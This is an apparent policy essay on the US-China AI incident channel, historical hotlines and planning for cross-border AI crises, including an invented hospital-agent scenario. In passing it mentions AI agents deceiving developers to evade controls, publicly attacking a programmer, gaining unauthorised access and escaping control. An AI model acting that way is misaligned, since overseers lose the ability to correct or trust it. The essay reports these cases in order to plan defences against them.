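Leaders tend to need a hotline when answering it is politically hardest, whereas officers who meet every year can deal with a dangerous manoeuvre while it is still a minor complaint. Under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, American and Soviet officers reviewed the previous year's incidents together, and they kept meeting after the invasion of Afghanistan and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. Each side learned how the other gave orders and which behaviour it found threatening. This knowledge also makes it easier to judge the other side's explanation in an emergency.

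The Chinese case is less encouraging. China suspended the maritime meetings in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, had visited Taiwan. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. But the increase had begun before the suspension, and American officials reported fewer dangerous interceptions after the two presidents met in November 2023, months before the maritime meetings resumed. Political leaders' decisions therefore probably mattered more than the maritime meetings.

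Since then the two militaries have met twice a year, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. In November 2026 they met in Shanghai while Trump and Xi were in Shenzhen. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026) reports that they reviewed how each side had followed the rules for encounters in the air and at sea.

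Routine messages can also keep a link working. Since 1988, Washington and Moscow have run permanently staffed centres to exchange notices about missiles and other weapons. In November 2024, when relations were terrible, Russia used this channel to warn the United States about 30 minutes before it fired a new type of missile at Ukraine. The notice reduced the risk that Americans would mistake the launch for a nuclear attack, though it did not help Ukraine.

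For AI, the nearest equivalent to the naval officers would be the people who test models and investigate incidents. They could compare notes on one real case every few months, starting with cases both governments have already made public. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly calls for "a habit of talking" between Washington and Beijing.

### From Geneva to the September announcement

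At a summit in California in November 2023, American and Chinese leaders authorised talks on the dangers of AI, and officials met in Geneva the following May. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Beijing tends to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The named officials who describe the talks are all American, but Chinese suspicion is understandable because Washington had been restricting China's supply of AI chips since 2022.

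In Peru in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement included no way to check compliance. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, valued it as proof that the two countries could do something together on AI. He said the incoming Trump administration had little interest in continuing the talks.

That changed after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. A senior American official said in May that the White House wanted a channel but had not decided how formal it should be. During Trump's visit to Beijing that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a safety protocol, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026).

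Bessent made a more specific proposal to Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the two governments would notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks excluded export controls on chips. Those controls had derailed the Geneva talks, but they were also the subject Beijing most wanted to reopen.

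On 25 September the White House announced an incident channel and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. China confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the difference should not change which incidents the channel covers.

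The announcement left most of the work undone. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that on 3 October Bessent said he still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree. He said earlier talks had covered uncontrolled agents and the use of AI by non-state groups for cyber or biological attacks. He thought China had become more interested after realising how powerful its own openly published models were, and cited a case in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. This is an American official's explanation of Chinese motives, and Beijing may have others.

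### The Shenzhen summit and the November exchange

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, The Straits Times reported. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. They discussed AI even though the United States had announced new chip controls three days before the summit.

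The Chinese and U.S. governments described the result differently. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication on AI risks and for AI to stay under human control, but does not mention the channel or military decisions. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that both leaders wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

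This would go further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons but be harder to apply. Launching a nuclear weapon is a distinct decision, while a commander could approve an operation in the morning and leave software to choose hundreds of targets by evening. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether approving the whole operation would be enough or whether a person would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has explained this or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. They could then have little influence on decisions even if they were involved in every one.

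It is unclear whether the separate exchange due by November took place, as neither government appears to have confirmed it or published a result. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in Taiwan's United Daily News, reported that the two governments had set the next dialogue for the 27th and that Bessent and He had led the first round in September. On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the meeting as planned.

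Washington could also count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue. If so, the exchange produced a general Chinese call for communication and an American account of a military understanding, but no published rules for the incident channel. The two presidents may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

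### What the public documents leave open

Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House's fact sheet does not define an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for using the channel would be an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Read literally, this would include the attack on Hugging Face, an American company, but not the break-in at Australia's Medicare. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That focus would probably exclude both cases.

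A 1971 Cold War agreement offers a more useful model. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or "unexplained" incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a nuclear war. Covering unexplained incidents matters for AI too, because a government may know that an AI agent has entered a foreign power grid long before it knows why.

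The news site Arab48 points out that the fact sheet does not name the agencies that will run the channel. Triolo suggests that technical staff in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies could do so. For now, Bessent and He also lead the two countries' trade talks, and according to United Daily News, the two sides are preparing the AI dialogue within the same framework. The channel therefore has powerful sponsors, but a tariff dispute could interrupt it, just as the visit to Taiwan interrupted the maritime meetings. A separate duty office would be easier to keep open.

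Governments can only share information they have, and Triolo says the United States and China would first need domestic rules that make major AI companies report serious incidents. China already has such a rule for serious cyber incidents, but California's law does not require that reports reach the federal government. US officials could therefore learn from Beijing, rather than from the American developer, that the developer's AI agent was in a Chinese network.

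Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, wants the governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such duties could prevent some incidents, but they would take longer to negotiate than a reporting rule.

Triolo expects the channel's survival in tense periods to depend on how it protects sensitive information. A government that fully describes a break-in to a rival can also reveal how well it monitors its own networks. A first message could therefore be limited to which systems are affected, when the activity began, whether it has stopped, and the phone number of an engineer who can answer questions. Neither government has announced any limit on how the other may use such a message.

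### A symbol or a first step?

Sceptics can point out that two months of announcements produced no definition, no named office and no public opening date. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed strong regulation of AI. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, said the results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. The calls China left unanswered also suggest that a working line can fail when it is needed. A symbolic channel could do harm if officials relied on it and neglected other ways to reach each other.

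Earlier channels between rival powers also began without detailed rules, which gives optimists a decent argument. The memorandum that created the 1963 hotline did not define which incidents leaders should report. Rules on nuclear accidents followed in 1971, and rules for ships in 1972. The US-China maritime consultations ran for 16 years before the two sides agreed on rules for encounters. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that even a modest agreement in November could be a foundation for more.

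The 1963 hotline had equipment, operators and hourly tests, all of which are missing now, and it began operating 71 days after the two governments signed the memorandum. A first step today needs at least that much, but it requires no agreement on chips, regulation or whose models are more dangerous. If the two governments now name duty offices and exchange test messages in the next few months, the optimistic reading will be much more plausible. A notice about a minor incident would be stronger evidence, because it would show that officials were willing to use the channel before a crisis.

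### What the line offers other countries

Third countries benefit if the line prevents the two largest AI powers from mistaking an accident for an attack. A conflict between the United States and China could disrupt chip supplies, shipping and cloud services everywhere. But neither power has promised to pass warnings on to other countries. If Washington told Beijing that an AI agent was attacking common banking software, Kenya might hear nothing, even if its banks used it.

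During the 1967 war, a warning did reach a third country. After Johnson explained the flights towards the Liberty, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. Egypt was at war nearby and could also have misread the aircraft. But it got the message because Moscow chose to forward it to a friendly government, and countries without a powerful friend could not have counted on this.

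Washington is unlikely to accept a direct line to a large international body. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The two governments could instead agree to a much narrower duty to forward warnings. Whichever one confirmed a danger would tell any other country whose systems were probably affected, without revealing the source or the technical details.

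Other countries can also seek direct lines. France and Britain arranged links with Moscow in the 1960s, and Britain signed an agreement with Moscow on incidents at sea in 1986, 14 years after the United States did. West Germany, Canada and France had signed similar agreements by 1989. In return for a direct line, a country such as Malaysia, which hosts many data centres, could help both powers find and disconnect a runaway agent.

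## Which arrangements would work in an AI crisis

Nuclear notification, shared oil stocks and naval hotlines each suit a particular kind of emergency, and an AI crisis may not resemble any of them. Some researchers have therefore looked for features shared by past crises that led to cooperation.

### When a crisis leads to cooperation

Wilkinson and colleagues compare the 2008 financial crisis with WannaCry and COVID-19. They conclude that the response to the financial crisis succeeded because four conditions held at once: the harm hit all the major powers, experts understood the cause, suitable institutions already existed, and those institutions had enough accepted authority to act quickly. During the pandemic, by contrast, governments disputed the origin of the virus and WHO had no power to enforce its advice.

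Three cases cannot show that these conditions caused the cooperation. Four conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, and three cases cover at most three of them. All four were present in 2008, so that case cannot show which ones mattered. The pandemic also differed from the banking crisis in ways not on the list, such as lasting for years and requiring sacrifices from nearly everyone. Wilkinson and colleagues also chose the cases partly because the responses differed.

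The condition about institutions is also hard to apply in advance. WHO existed in 2020, but the paper treats it as too weak to count. If an institution counts as suitable only after it has succeeded, the condition can't explain why it succeeded. Governments could make the condition testable by asking before a crisis whether the institution has staff on duty at night, whether it can demand information, and who has to obey it.

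The paper mainly explains the reforms that follow a crisis, not the response during it. Governments harmed each other at the start of the 2008 financial crisis even though all four conditions were met. In the first two weeks of October, Ireland's bank guarantee was drawing deposits out of British banks, and Britain froze the assets of Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank.

Research on "warning shots", events that reveal a larger danger without causing a global catastrophe, leads to a similar list of conditions. Both lists include a clear cause and existing institutions, but this one requires only that the harm cross borders, not that it hit every major power. Chernobyl meets this weaker condition, because the United States received little fallout but still supported the new conventions. The two lists draw partly on the same events, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

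According to the warning-shot research, a workable solution must also be ready. The main example is the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy it. Governments signed a general convention in March 1985, two months before scientists reported a hole over Antarctica. DuPont, the largest producer of the gases, came to support international limits as substitutes became more promising. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to cut back on the gases. Scientists did not confirm that the gases had caused the hole until after the signing, so governments can sometimes act on a well-supported theory before they have proof.

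An event that leads to no treaty can still lead to a useful institution. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear companies founded an institute to inspect each other's plants. Operators in other countries copied the idea after Chernobyl.

Shared harm is the most worrying condition for AI because the harm from a crisis may not be shared. If an AI agent disables hospitals in Kenya, the United States and China may lose nothing. Governments cannot choose whom a crisis will hurt, but they can build institutions and settle who has authority, so they should focus their preparation on these two tasks.

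### What governments would need to be able to do

Mengesha and colleagues designed their planning pilot so that governments would not have to predict which crisis will come. Such predictions can mislead planners. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread, as happened with COVID-19. In the United States, 12 of the 15 scenarios used to draw up a national list of emergency capabilities involved terrorism.

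The team chose four classes of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each class, it picked three features, each with two possible values. For cyberattacks, the features were whether anyone intended the harm, whether only a few people had access to the AI, and whether the AI acted without human approval. The team then looked for scenarios to cover the eight possible combinations. This produces more variety than asking experts which crises they fear most.

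Each ability combines an action with a target, such as containing a deployed system. The raters asked whether a scenario created a need for the ability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then scored its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. Governments can apply different rules to the same ratings, and a cautious one might count only abilities that do no harm to third parties.

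Coordination ranked near the top under most rules, but the results on preparation may be more useful. The team judged that governments would have to prepare 12 of the 13 rated abilities in advance. The gap between needing an ability and being able to improvise it was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing health and cyber agencies could do part of the work.

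In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 abilities were necessary. If each of the 12 had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, all 12 would work only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). A government that prepares most of what it needs could therefore still fail.

One of the rating rules probably inflates the ratings for coordination. Raters assumed that the later steps an ability relies on would work, so a warning got credit for a shutdown that somebody else had to carry out. The pilot also assumed a generally competent government and did not measure what any real one can do, so it is best read as a checklist for an exercise.

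### An invented case, hour by hour

A developer in state A has built an agent that protects hospital computers from intruders. It runs on a cloud service in state B, A's rival, because B's data centres are cheap. The agent protects 60 hospitals in state C and 90 in other countries.

At hour 0 the developer sends a faulty update to the hospitals in C. The agent starts treating ordinary logins as attacks and locks doctors and nurses out of patients' records. The other 90 hospitals are due to get the same update at hour 36. The servers in B hold the data needed to restore the accounts. Under present arrangements, the crisis could go like this:

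| Hour | State C | Developer and state A | Cloud company and state B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hospitals postpone operations and suspect ransomware | The developer's software counts the lockouts as blocked attacks | The servers run normally |
| 24 | The national response team traces the lockouts to the agent and emails the developer's support address | Nobody has read the email, and officials know nothing | The company sees no incident to report |
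| 72 | Hospitals are installing a repair that arrived at hour 60 | With 150 hospitals affected, officials suggest that B tampered with the servers | B denies it and refuses to share the server logs |

Suppose the developer needs 10 hours to write a repair once its engineers see C's evidence, and the hospitals need another 24 hours to install it. Under present arrangements, the engineers see the evidence at hour 50. The next table shows how much an earlier warning would help. One hospital locked out for one hour counts as one hospital-hour.

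| Engineers see the evidence | Repair ready | Hospitals affected | Hospital-hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 2 | Hour 12 | 60 | 2,160 |
| Hour 24 | Hour 34 | 60 | 3,480 |
| Hour 48 | Hour 58 | 150 | 9,060 |
| Hour 50 | Hour 60 | 150 | 9,360 |

A warning at hour 24 lets the developer cancel the second round of updates and reduces the loss by 63%, while a warning at hour 48 reduces it by only 3%. The numbers are invented, but real updates also go out on schedules, so a modest delay in the warning can make the loss much larger.

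### Agreed triggers

To send a warning at hour 2, officials in C need to know that the event qualifies. Under the procedure by Gomez and colleagues, officials first check whether AI was a cause and whether a legal exemption applies. They then escalate three kinds of event immediately, before harm is confirmed: an AI system helps someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, somebody steals a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a model. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that such cases leave little time to intervene and that nobody can see the whole path from the fault to the harm.

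The remaining criteria cover severity, spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses. Officials can also group small incidents with the same root cause and judge their combined harm. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly apply only after harm has occurred. Gomez and colleagues found only one clause in the two laws that clearly applies before then, SB 53's provision on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls.

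The hospital case shows a weakness in the procedure, because the question about AI's role could prevent escalation. At hour 2, C's officials know that 60 hospitals have lost access to their records, but they suspect ransomware. The procedure allows for different levels of confidence, but this question was enough to exclude the alleged ricin plot. What counts as losing control is also open to interpretation. Gomez and colleagues recommended only an alert about an agent that had, on its own, publicly attacked a programmer for rejecting its code.

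A trigger for the first hours should therefore use facts that officials can observe. It could be that staff at five hospitals with the same AI supplier lose access within an hour, whatever the reason. EU rules for banks and other financial firms already use measurable thresholds, such as whether an incident affects more than 100,000 clients or lasts longer than 24 hours. Gomez and Machado recommend that authorities define measurable substitutes for legal phrases that nobody can test under time pressure.

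A sensitive trigger also causes false alarms. Suppose authorities receive 1,000 odd reports a year, of which 10 are real emergencies. A trigger that catches 90% of the emergencies and goes off for 5% of the other reports produces 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones. The trigger is still worth having if a correct alarm prevents at least 5.5 times as much harm as a false one causes. This is easily true if the alarm only leads to a phone call at night, but may not be if it closes a data centre. Mengesha warns that repeated false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the standards. Officials should therefore start with a step that does little harm if the alarm is false, such as a call, and save more disruptive steps until they know more.

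A trigger closes the timing gap because C no longer has to wait for a diagnosis, but the information gap remains if C's only contact is the developer's support desk.

### A rapid-response network

Just Security proposes that national AI institutes, including a Chinese counterpart, make binding commitments to exchange data within 24 to 48 hours when harm from AI crosses a border. Governments would also sign agreements to notify each other and accept a minimum duty to respond that every signatory could meet under its own law. The proposal needs no new treaty organisation, and Just Security expects governments could activate the notification agreements within months.

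Wilkinson and colleagues would start with rapid-response teams from allied countries, because those countries already trust each other and share intelligence. A network of allies would be easier to create than one that includes rivals, but less valuable in a case like this one, because it would leave out B, which has the server logs. The first message to B could contain very little information, since B only needs to know which servers to preserve.

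With a staffed network, C's institute calls A's at hour 2, and A's institute wakes the developer's engineers. The developer can cancel the second round of updates and finish a repair by hour 12. The 24-to-48-hour deadline would suit an incident like the Grok images, which built up over days, but here it could let the warning arrive too late for 90 hospitals. A better rule would require a short first notice within an hour or two and fuller evidence within a day.

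The network closes the information gap between A and C, but it cannot make the developer act, and it cannot obtain B's logs unless B takes part.

### Prepared agreements and emergency powers

An "off-the-shelf" agreement is one that governments draft before a crisis. In the version Wilkinson and colleagues propose, the draft settles the main duties and how to carry them out, and governments then choose additional modules to fit the crisis. Their model is the Kigali Amendment, a 2016 agreement to reduce certain greenhouse gases used in refrigeration. A draft had existed for years, so negotiators could move quickly once they had political support.

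The amendment still took effect only in 2019. An unsigned draft can speed up reforms after a crisis, but it would not help hospitals at hour 24. Hospitals would need an agreement that is already in force and has a trigger to activate it, like the oil importers' sharing rules. Wilkinson and colleagues also suggest that international bodies prepare procedures they can use under their existing powers, without waiting for a treaty.

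In the hospital case, A could promise to order its developer to pause the agent and release a repair, and B could promise to keep the servers running and preserve the logs. These promises would close most of the gap in measures. But the agreement could do serious damage if it required the wrong measure. If it required every host country to disconnect a malfunctioning agent, B would stop the lockouts but cut off the data needed to restore the accounts. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that containing an AI system can itself do heavy damage, and that containing one across borders requires either coordinating with other states or violating their sovereignty.

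The safest common measures for the first hours are those officials can reverse, such as stopping new actions while keeping the data. Mengesha's proposed Scenario Response Registry could expose conflicts between organizations' plans before a crisis. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file their plans for specified scenarios with a public authority. The authority could then see, for example, that a developer's repair needs servers that a cloud company plans to switch off. Companies could also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised. Companies would be reluctant to reveal detailed plans to rivals, so the registry could restrict access to those plans.

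To keep its promise, A also needs a domestic law that gives its officials the power to issue the order. Governments can abuse such powers, for instance by declaring an AI emergency to shut down a service that protesters use. Wilkinson and colleagues propose defined triggers, limits set by judges and strict transparency. The law could also require each order to name the system and the danger, and to expire after 72 hours unless a court extends it. The Fable 5 order would have been easier to check under such a law, since the government would have had to explain its concern to a judge even if the evidence stayed secret. These safeguards would not slow the first order, because the court would review it afterwards.

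### A coordinator at the UN

The main argument for putting a coordinator at the UN is that States A, B and C are almost certainly all members, whereas C may not belong to the network of AI institutes. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, the UN and its partners began assigning a lead agency to each field of disaster relief, such as health or shelter, so that governments would know whom to approach. A UN coordinator for AI could likewise name in advance who leads on hospitals or banks, keep a list of national contacts, and have staff on duty at all hours.

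Wilkinson and colleagues point out that the UN generally cannot override states on technology and lacks the speed and expertise to keep up with AI. Its consensus procedures can also weaken an agreement until everyone can accept it. They suggest a narrower role, with the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies writing procedures for cross-border incidents. The US government would probably resist anything more ambitious because it opposes global governance of AI.

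In the hospital case, the coordinator could help most with attribution. It could ask A for the faulty update and B for the logs, then give both to engineers from countries that neither government distrusts. If the lockouts began within minutes of the update and the engineers found no sign of an intruder in the logs, A would find it hard to keep blaming B. If B withheld the logs, the engineers could still test the update on a copy of the agent to see whether it could cause the lockouts, though this would not rule out tampering.

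Even with every proposal in place, C's hospitals would lose at least a day to repairs. Only more technicians could shorten the repairs, so a shared reserve of technicians would help.

### Matching arrangements to gaps

The ratings below are judgements based on how the older arrangements performed and on the hospital case.

| Arrangement | Information | Timing | Measures | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
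| Duty to notify other states | Strong | Some | Weak | Weak |
| Agreed triggers | Weak | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Network of technical teams | Strong | Some | Some | Some |
| Shared reserves and credit | Weak | Some | Strong | Weak |
| Agreement already in force, with emergency powers | Some | Some | Strong | Weak |
| Direct line between rivals | Some | Some | Weak | Some |
| UN coordinator | Some | Weak | Weak | Some |

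Several combinations cover the first three gaps. For example, a trigger, a network and an agreement already in force would cover them for countries that take part in all three. Attribution is harder because a suspect may be able to withhold the evidence. The other measures should therefore work before anyone has settled who was to blame, as pausing the agent would.

### Which differences to keep

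Coordination can also make every country fail together. Suppose five countries suffer the same fault and can choose between two repairs, only one of which works. Experts give the first repair a 60% chance. A country that chooses wrongly loses a day before it can try the other. If all five choose the first repair, they lose an average of 2 country-days (0.4 × 5), but they have a 40% chance of all being down at once.

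If one country tries the second repair, the average loss rises to 2.2 country-days (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4), but at least one country is sure to recover on the first day. That country could then take patients from its neighbours. Governments may reasonably accept a slightly higher average loss to avoid all failing at the same time.

Varied national responses are much less attractive when one country's weak defence lets an intruder attack the others. Governments then need a common minimum, such as closing the flaw the intruder uses, even if they differ on everything else.

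For slower harms, such as distress linked to chatbots, governments can learn from different national rules only if they measure the same thing. Gomez and colleagues note that OpenAI's figure for psychosis and related risks counts users, while Anthropic has counted conversations that could leave a user with less control over their own judgement or choices. The figures overlap, but nobody can add or compare them. If one country restricted therapy chatbots and its neighbour allowed them, the two governments could find out whose patients were better off only by agreeing on a common measure before the rules took effect.
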